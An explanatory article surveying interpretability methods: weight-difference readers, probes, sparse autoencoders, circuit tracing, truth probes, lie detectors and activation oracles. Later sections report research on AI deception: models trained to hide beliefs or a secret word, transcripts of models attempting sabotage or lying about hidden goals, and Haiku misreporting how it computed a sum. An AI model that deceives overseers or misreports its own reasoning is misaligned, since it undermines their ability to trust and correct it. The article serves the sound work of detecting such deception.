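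The matrix of capitals shows how much this can help. Its four entries alone didn't reveal which pairs it stored. Suppose, though, that we have the matrix from before and after the edit that gave France the capital Warsaw:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.4 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both rows of the difference are multiples of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is France's key, and both columns are multiples of $(-1, 1)$, which is Warsaw minus Paris. We can therefore read the key and the change in value from the difference, except for their lengths and a shared sign. To learn that the key belongs to France, we would still need the rest of the model. A real fine-tuning run adds many pairs at once, so some of the ambiguity returns.

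Having the base model only helps a reader that can isolate the difference between the two models. In Goworek and colleagues' results, Astra did worse on the model that had been poisoned by a little extra training, but it had no code to subtract one file from the other and could rarely tell which model came first. The changes were also small and spread over all the weights.

In 2025 Goel, Kim, Shavit and Wang introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe in words how its weights have changed. Chen and colleagues object that such methods have worked only in narrow, purpose-built domains, and that they readily produce made-up descriptions when a weight change contains no information. They designed their own method, Imprint Reader, to address both problems.

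They begin by training a temporary copy of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on questions and answers about one new fact or one new habit. They keep only the difference in its weights and add it to a second copy, the Reader. Then they ask the Reader a general question, such as what it has just learned, and train it to give the right description. The questions are chosen independently of the fact. If $M$ is the question and $K$ is what the copy learned, then

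$$I(M;K) = 0$$

so the wording can't give the answer away. In some training rounds they add no difference at all, or random numbers, and teach the Reader to reply that it has learned nothing. This discourages it from making up a plausible answer every time.

The Reader had little success on new examples. Chen and colleagues let it make 100 attempts at each difference and counted it as successful if a second language model judged at least one description correct. It succeeded for 2% of facts and 16% of habits. With 100 attempts, some of these successes could be lucky guesses, perhaps more for habits than for specific facts. Another measurement gives better evidence that the Reader was reading something. It assigned each token of the correct description a probability about 13% higher, on average, when given the right difference than when given one from another example of the same type.

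Asking about the right subject brought out the new facts, because Chen and colleagues had kept only facts that the retrained copy could answer a question about and the original model couldn't. But 100 attempts to describe a new fact without knowing its subject nearly always failed. The Reader avoids the need to think of the right question, but it still requires running the weights, because the difference becomes part of a working model that has to produce the answer.

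### An old method in new hands

Much of the argument about the MIT post is about what to call Astra's ability. The post's subtitle says that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Matthew Honnibal called the post misleading. He objected, according to Goworek and colleagues, that only three of its experiments used raw weights alone. In all the experiments on language models, Astra could also use Python, and in the one that improved a Qwen model, it could run the model too. Goedecke argued that language models aren't superhuman at reading weights. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network, called the work cool but thought it showed that Astra was surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research, not that it had some spooky new power.

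Honnibal's objection to the word "natively" is strong. But whether a model does the arithmetic itself or writes a program to do it matters less to the question of whether anyone can read a network from its weights. Running the network is different, because that requires inputs. Nanda's description fits the best results well. Claude found copying heads with a method that people had published in 2021, without being told to use it. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that such abilities probably emerged only because the models had trained on earlier experiments by people. If so, the models may make human methods much faster but leave them with the same limits.

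Language models are quickly getting better at reading weights, which supports the enthusiasts' view. Goworek and colleagues also gave the game-playing networks to older models. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. But these networks are tiny, and reading the first layer helps on the test.

The most complete reading in any of these studies was of a Breakout-playing network that Astra had written from scratch, without training. Goworek and colleagues gave its weights and the rules of the game to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions, and asked each to translate the network into Python without running any part of it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Both models also correctly explained that two hidden neurons track the ball's direction, four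 predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. They correctly noted that the network ignores the bricks. Even without the rules, each model produced a program that matched the network on every possible board.

For that network, the weights alone were enough to work out everything it did, but its design made this unusually easy. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights weren't zero, so a reader could ignore the other 96%. The nonzero weights leading into the second layer were also so large that that layer's neurons acted as on/off switches. Language models had written all the networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled this way. In a network trained on Breakout in the usual way, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08, so a reader can't start by skipping most of them.

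## What can be measured inside a model while it runs?

Weights are hard to read partly because the same weights have to handle every possible input. Most interpretability research therefore studies the activations that particular inputs produce. These are easy to record in an open model but hard to interpret.

### Probes

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from other words. We run it on sentences in which somebody has marked the nouns, record the vector $h$ at each word, and train a probe to predict the marks. A linear probe computes

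$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the word is a noun. Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$ but doesn't change the model. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and 0 becomes 50%.

In a model whose vectors have only two entries, training might give $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. For a word with the vector $(1.5, 0.5)$, $w\cdot h + b = 3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, and the probability is 88%. For a word with the vector $(0.2, 0.9)$, the sum is −1 and the probability is 27%. The probe measures only how far each vector points in the direction of $w$, and a real probe does the same with thousands of entries.

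High accuracy doesn't prove that the model distinguishes nouns, because the probe may have learned that distinction itself. The vector at the word "table" contains enough information to identify the word. A powerful probe could therefore memorise from its training examples that "table" is usually a noun, even if the model made no such distinction. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

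They proposed a check called a control task. Their real task was to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same tags at random and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "table" might always count as a past-tense verb. No language model could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

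$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one did almost as well on the control, where the labels are meaningless. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons barely affected its accuracy and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

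Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that a model's activations contain nothing relevant to random labels. Each label depends on the word it is attached to, and the activations contain information about that word, so a good score on the control isn't due to the probe alone.

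Researchers still use these controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for a yes-or-no task scored within 0.2 points of 50%, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe has found something the activations encode.

But a model can encode something and never use it. An intervention tests this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. With the two-entry probe, we can move the vector $(1.5, 0.5)$ to the opposite side of the boundary between nouns and other words:

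$$h' = h - \frac{2(w\cdot h+b)}{\|w\|^2}\,w = (1.5, 0.5) - 0.8\,(2,-1) = (-0.1, 1.3)$$

The probe's probability drops from 88% to 12%. We then let the model continue from the altered vector. If its predictions change as they should when a noun becomes, say, a verb, the model uses this direction. Zahedi and colleagues' country swap was this kind of intervention.

If removing a direction changes nothing, it's harder to draw a conclusion, because the model may have the same information in another direction, which a newly trained probe could find. *Refit the Probe* warns of this in its subtitle, which states that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test".

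### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires choosing a property to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this choice by cataloguing whatever the activations contain. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe the method as finding sparse, linear reconstructions of activations, which means rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

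To build one, researchers run the model on a great deal of text and record the vectors at one layer. An encoder then computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature in the dictionary, turning negative values into zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, giving a reconstruction $\hat h$. In a standard version, leaving out some constants,

$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}h), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

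Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the loss small. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so the network learns to use few of them. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

For example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the vector to explain is $(3,4)$. Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions reproduce it exactly, for a total strength of 7. A strength of 5 on the third also reproduces it exactly and incurs a smaller penalty, so the network should use that one. But the penalty also makes the network systematically underestimate the features it finds. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the strength is 4.5, not 5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their version to reduce the distortions the penalty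 causes.

The features come without names, so researchers, or a language model, label each one by looking at the passages in which it is strongest. Many features respond to something recognisable, whereas individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things because of superposition. Finding such features was the main achievement of sparse autoencoders, and it led many researchers to hope that the dictionary would list the concepts a model really uses.

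There may be no single correct list of a model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features found by a first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Both descriptions make sense, and the method doesn't show which one the model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the number of features to suit the task, or looking for a better method.

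In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders also failed a practical test. The test was to detect prompts in which the user intends harm, including prompts that use a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get around a model's safety training. They also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different jailbreaks.

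Ordinary linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single feature could fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected probes based on a few features to do well on the new prompts, because a probe on the full activations can pick up accidental differences in its training data. Linear probes also did worse when they received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction must have lost some of the relevant information.

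The team acknowledged that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe could have been combining many other concepts. The autoencoders also helped by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes. They still gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other groups had also had disappointing results.

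Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from many more datasets. Probes based on sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find the accidental correlations. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked for stronger methods to compare with. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind study, so the two results aren't entirely independent. Both studies tested how well methods detect properties the researchers had already chosen, which is what probes are for. They provide less evidence about how useful a dictionary is for finding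 properties nobody had thought of.

In 2026, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to suggest what to look for. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, find the features active in it, and then use some of those features to monitor other transcripts. A short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular word.

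One experimental approach averages the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a user asked a Qwen model for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95 (the right answer is 88). The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged one was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. When another model compared the two sets of features on a range of turns, it preferred the averaged ones as a full description 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged ones and 95% with the ordinary ones.

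The average includes the activations at the answer itself, so the feature could be a reaction to a mistake already in the text. The measurement therefore doesn't establish that the Qwen model knew 95 was wrong. Showing whether the model uses that information also requires an intervention.

### Tracing a sum

Features become more informative when researchers can see how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for this, called circuit tracing. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a feed-forward layer instead of reproducing their own input. In Anthropic's version, a feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The researchers trained 30 million such features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model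 Anthropic released in 2024.

To trace an answer, they run the model on a prompt and substitute the features for its feed-forward layers. They keep the model's own attention patterns and add a correction wherever the features get the numbers wrong, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, and the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

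$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them. The researchers draw the largest contributions as a graph and group features that have similar roles.

One of the prompts was "36+59=". The graph showed two parallel paths. In the first, features for numbers of roughly the right size fed into a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed into a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. That feature then fed into one for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose 95 over 85 or 105.

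Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for this conversation contained the same rough-estimate and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Its reply correctly explains why the answer is 95 but, like some other written reasoning, misreports how the model reached it.

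The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers had to check it with interventions in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The separation of the two paths is better supported, because suppressing the rough-size features also left the last-digit path intact.

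A different kind of text provided more precise confirmation. The same addition-table feature, for 6 + 9, was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

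Circuit tracing can also follow the recall of a fact. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph contained features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was apparently using a shortcut alongside the two steps through Texas.

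### What the tracing leaves out

These are successful cases that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. Because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model, it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. The features reconstructed Haiku's feed-forward outputs with an average error of 21.7%.

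Without corrections, the substitute's errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that it completed correctly but without great confidence. The substitute chose the same next token as the model only half the time. With corrections, the outputs match by design, but the two networks can still respond differently to an intervention. One layer after a change, the effects in the two networks pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. Complete graphs are also too large to read, so the researchers typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by around a fifth.

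A graph can predict the right output but misrepresent how the network computed it. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders like Anthropic's on a toy network whose workings were already known. The transcoders represented a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps, and the penalty that keeps the number of active features low encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar effect. When each layer had its own transcoder, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other in a long chain, which was absent when they used the version that spans layers.

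Other researchers describe addition as closer to what the small network did when it added on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape that records a number's size and its position on a circle. They propose that the models add by rotation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations and also handles months. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features capture much the same method in rougher and finer versions. If so, "rough estimate plus last digit" is one of several useful descriptions of the calculation.

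These gaps matter most when tracing finds nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed one.

### In search of truth

In the tracing experiments, a feature for Texas helped Haiku answer "Austin". This doesn't seem enough to say that the model *believes* Dallas is in Texas, since the same feature could be active while it wrote a story in which Dallas was not in Texas. The most direct tests of whether we can read a model's beliefs use truth probes, which are meant to predict from its activations whether a statement is true.

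The usual way to train a probe requires the right answers, which are unavailable in exactly the cases where a model might know more than the researchers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and one ending in "No" ($x^-$). They subtracted the average activations of each group, to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, and trained a linear probe to minimise

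$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, as they should if exactly one is true. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

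The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Probes trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. Another test used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions, to see whether a model would continue in the same way. Most models didn't, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on this model stayed above 82%. The model seemed to have knowledge that it wasn't expressing.

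Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, replied that nothing in the loss is specific to truth. Take any property $h(q)$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h(q)$. Then

$$L = \big[h(q) - h(q)\big]^2 + \min\{h(q),\,1-h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

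so a probe for even numbers of letters is as good, by this measure, as a perfect probe for truth. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute every such property or that training would find it. To see what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They gave these to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and looked for a probe that would tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

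In a more realistic version, the prompt described someone called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The activations still contained information about the review itself, but it was less prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption behind the failure. Burns and colleagues' method removes the most prominent difference between the paired prompts and assumes that the next most prominent one is truth.

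The prompt told the model that everyone copies Alice, which arguably encouraged it to adopt her view. With a model further trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat her opinion emphatically to get an equally clear result. But the method is still unreliable, because a researcher who didn't know the right answers couldn't tell whether a probe had found the model's view, Alice's, or something else.

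Also in 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested truth probes, some trained with the right answers and some without, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. Some did well on simple statements but badly on the same statements with "not" added, which suggests they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

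### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like. Accuracy means that the representation should generally be right about subjects we have reason to expect the model to know well. Coherence means that it should follow logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out as probable. Uniformity means that the same representation should work across different subjects, such as capital cities and animals. Use means that the model should rely on the representation to produce its output.

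None of these is enough on its own. The even-letters probe is perfectly coherent. A probe trained on the right answers could be accurate because it detects what most people believe, or what sounds like an encyclopedia. Interventions help test whether a model uses a feature, but a model can also use features that have nothing to do with belief. For example, the features for numbers ending in 6 clearly affected Haiku's answer, but they would not count as a belief about the sum.

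Uniformity is the criterion most open to objection. If a model represents how a knight moves only through scattered rules of thumb, it may have no common marker that separates true from false statements about chess, let alone one that also covers geography. We might still want to say that it knows the rule. The criterion of use also needs care when a model lies. The model doesn't state the fact it is concealing, so the influence of that fact's representation has to show up in some other way, perhaps in helping the model avoid the truth.

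In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for a more ambitious goal, which is to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that Paris is the capital of France or wanting to win a game. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would use the facts about a model's computation to produce a running list of as many of its attitudes as possible. Extensions would record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it. Chalmers acknowledges that this would be difficult.

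Features don't provide such a list, because a feature for Paris represents a topic rather than a claim about it. The feature for "the sum is near 92" does resemble a claim, but the model's attitude toward it is unclear. Haiku might be said to believe it, or to be using it as a provisional estimate while computing 95. In the Alice experiment, a log would have to separate what the model believes about a review from what it believes Alice thinks.

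A sceptic could object that language models have no beliefs or desires, and that the log's entries would therefore be false. The log might still be useful if its entries predicted how the model would behave in new situations. No log could list every belief, because each one implies endless others. Anyone who believes that Eeyore is a donkey presumably also believes that he isn't a teapot, so someone would have to decide what to include. The content of a belief can also depend on things outside the model, so Chalmers lets the logging system use facts about the model's environment. But then reading the model's activations would no longer be enough.

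### Truth and lie detectors since 2025

Recent experiments give some support to the idea of a truth direction but suggest that it isn't uniform. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the truth of factual statements becomes readable in early layers but separates from other properties, such as whether the sentence contains a negation, only in the middle layers. The truth of arithmetic statements continues to emerge through the late layers. Telling the model to judge whether statements are correct also changes the direction a probe learns. When judging a statement required counting more than two items in a list, a probe's accuracy could fall to chance, even if the facts involved were of a kind the model had learned.

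Probes for lies face a similar problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who deny obvious facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. This is another case of the Alice problem, although here the researchers had the right answers to check against.

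If models represent different kinds of deception in different ways, researchers could train a separate probe for each kind, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests, or train a more flexible probe on many kinds of falsehood. The most encouraging recent result comes from the second approach. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on what it describes as the most diverse set of falsehoods so far, then tested them on tasks unlike their training examples, including long records of models attempting sabotage and models lying about a hidden goal. It reports that the probes were effective, even at catching deception that the models hadn't put into words.

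To evaluate any lie detector, researchers need cases in which they know what the model believes. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on such lies in 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, and found that the detectors did better on more capable models. But a model that lies on request may differ from one that has its own reasons to lie, so Cooney also trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Both activation probes did much worse on these models, and so did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's next words.

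Only a language model that read the written reasoning stayed reliable, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. He notes that the comparison favoured the language model, because he had confirmed the hidden beliefs by finding them in the same reasoning it read.

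## Can a model's internal states be translated into sentences?

Researchers train a probe to answer one question they chose in advance, and somebody has to label the features of a sparse autoencoder. An activation explainer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary sentences, which is more convenient. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, whether or not the description comes from the activations.

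The first step in this direction produced only single words. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist described the logit lens, which applies a model's final scoring step to an earlier layer, as Merullo and colleagues did with GPT2-Medium. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that scores the next token, the lens computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

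Here, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method works best in late layers, where the vectors are already close to their final form.

Two methods from 2024 replaced the scoring step with a whole language model. Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, pastes an activation into a copy of the model while the copy processes another prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the copy continue the text. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains the copy to answer questions about activations recorded from conversations in which an assistant was told to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. The training questions are about the assistant's behaviour, and the right answers come from the instruction it was given.

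### Asking an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider range of tasks, in the hope that they would answer any question about any activation. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it describes. Its prompt contains the layer number, one question mark for each activation, and then the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks only hold places. In an early layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching question mark, after rescaling it to the same length:

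$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

If the oracle's vector is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the activation is $(0, 2)$, the activation is rescaled to $(0, 5)$ and the oracle continues from $(3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9)$. Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes, but it removes the information about their original size.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle received the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after them. Examples of this last kind need no labels, so they can be made from any text.

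All three tasks concern information in the text. To test whether an oracle could also recover information that wasn't there, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. They gave a fine-tuned model only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva", recorded its activations, and asked the oracle what Maria's favourite food was. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, which had not been trained on the biographies. On three open models, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%.

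Asking the fine-tuned models directly would have been much easier, since they answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly. They did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, though, so perhaps their activations didn't represent the facts very robustly. An oracle is more useful when the model won't answer. In another test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

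The oracles also make many wrong guesses. They aren't trained to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even when they have little evidence.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

Suppose a model reads a text about the United States, and someone asks an explainer for the country's currency. If the explainer answers "dollar", it may have decoded that from the model's activations. But it may have decoded only that the text mentions the United States, then supplied the currency from its own weights. In that case, the answer shows only what the model was reading, which the researchers already knew.

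Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of facts used in earlier studies, including currencies and athletes' sports. A LatentQA explainer built from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% accuracy. The same model, given the text and the question but no activations, also averaged 64%. Patchscopes reached 38%, even though the researchers counted it as correct if any of its many attempts contained the answer.

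They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions using the reconstructed text. Its average was again about 64%. An explainer could therefore do as well as LatentQA on these questions by recovering the text and ignoring everything else in the activations.

A better test needs a target model and an explainer that have learned different facts. Li and colleagues invented people whose names suggested where they came from and what they liked, and trained a target model on their biographies. Given the activations for a name, the LatentQA explainer got the person's country right 72% of the time. The researchers then shuffled the attributes so that the names no longer suggested them, and trained a second target model. Accuracy fell to 3%, and the explainer's answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts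 the second model had learned. When the attributes were made up, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero.

A reverse test paired an explainer that had been trained on facts about invented people with a target model that had not been trained on them. A faithful explainer should have failed, but this one gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these could have been lucky guesses, but the explainer could only have learned the made-up answers in its own training.

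Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with Maria Silva passes this kind of test. The researchers also shuffled the attributes, and their oracles had never been given the biographies, so neither stereotypes nor memory can explain why the oracles did better than an untrained copy. Accuracy on the open models also rose as the researchers added more kinds of training task. This is good evidence that an oracle can read some facts the text doesn't contain. But accuracy averaged 14%, so about six in seven answers were wrong, and a single answer is of little use without another way to check it.

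The same objection applies to most other tests of oracles, because the right answer can usually be inferred from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training data and using activations from several layers at once, but it still lists text reconstruction as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

### From activation to text and back

Researchers can't simply train a model to describe activations by giving it correct examples, because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a second model to turn each description back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the same information.

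The target model, which doesn't change during the process, first reads a text. The researchers record its activation $h$ at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives $h$ in place of one token's vector in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads only those paragraphs and computes a vector $\hat h$. Training tries to reduce the average squared distance between the two vectors:

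$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions become more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how good the reconstructions are as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

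Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3–0.4 before the reinforcement learning and 0.6–0.8 after it. At 0.7, the error is 30% of the error from always giving the average.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is true, or even that its words mean what they seem to. The two models could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must have been in the ordinary meaning of the text.

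The verbaliser could also score well by copying the text the target model had read. The reconstructor comes from the same model, so it could read the copy and compute almost the same activation. The descriptions do sometimes quote the input, but they can't reproduce all of it because they are under 500 tokens long and the training texts were longer. A good summary of the input might still allow a fairly good reconstruction without including anything about what the target model did with it.

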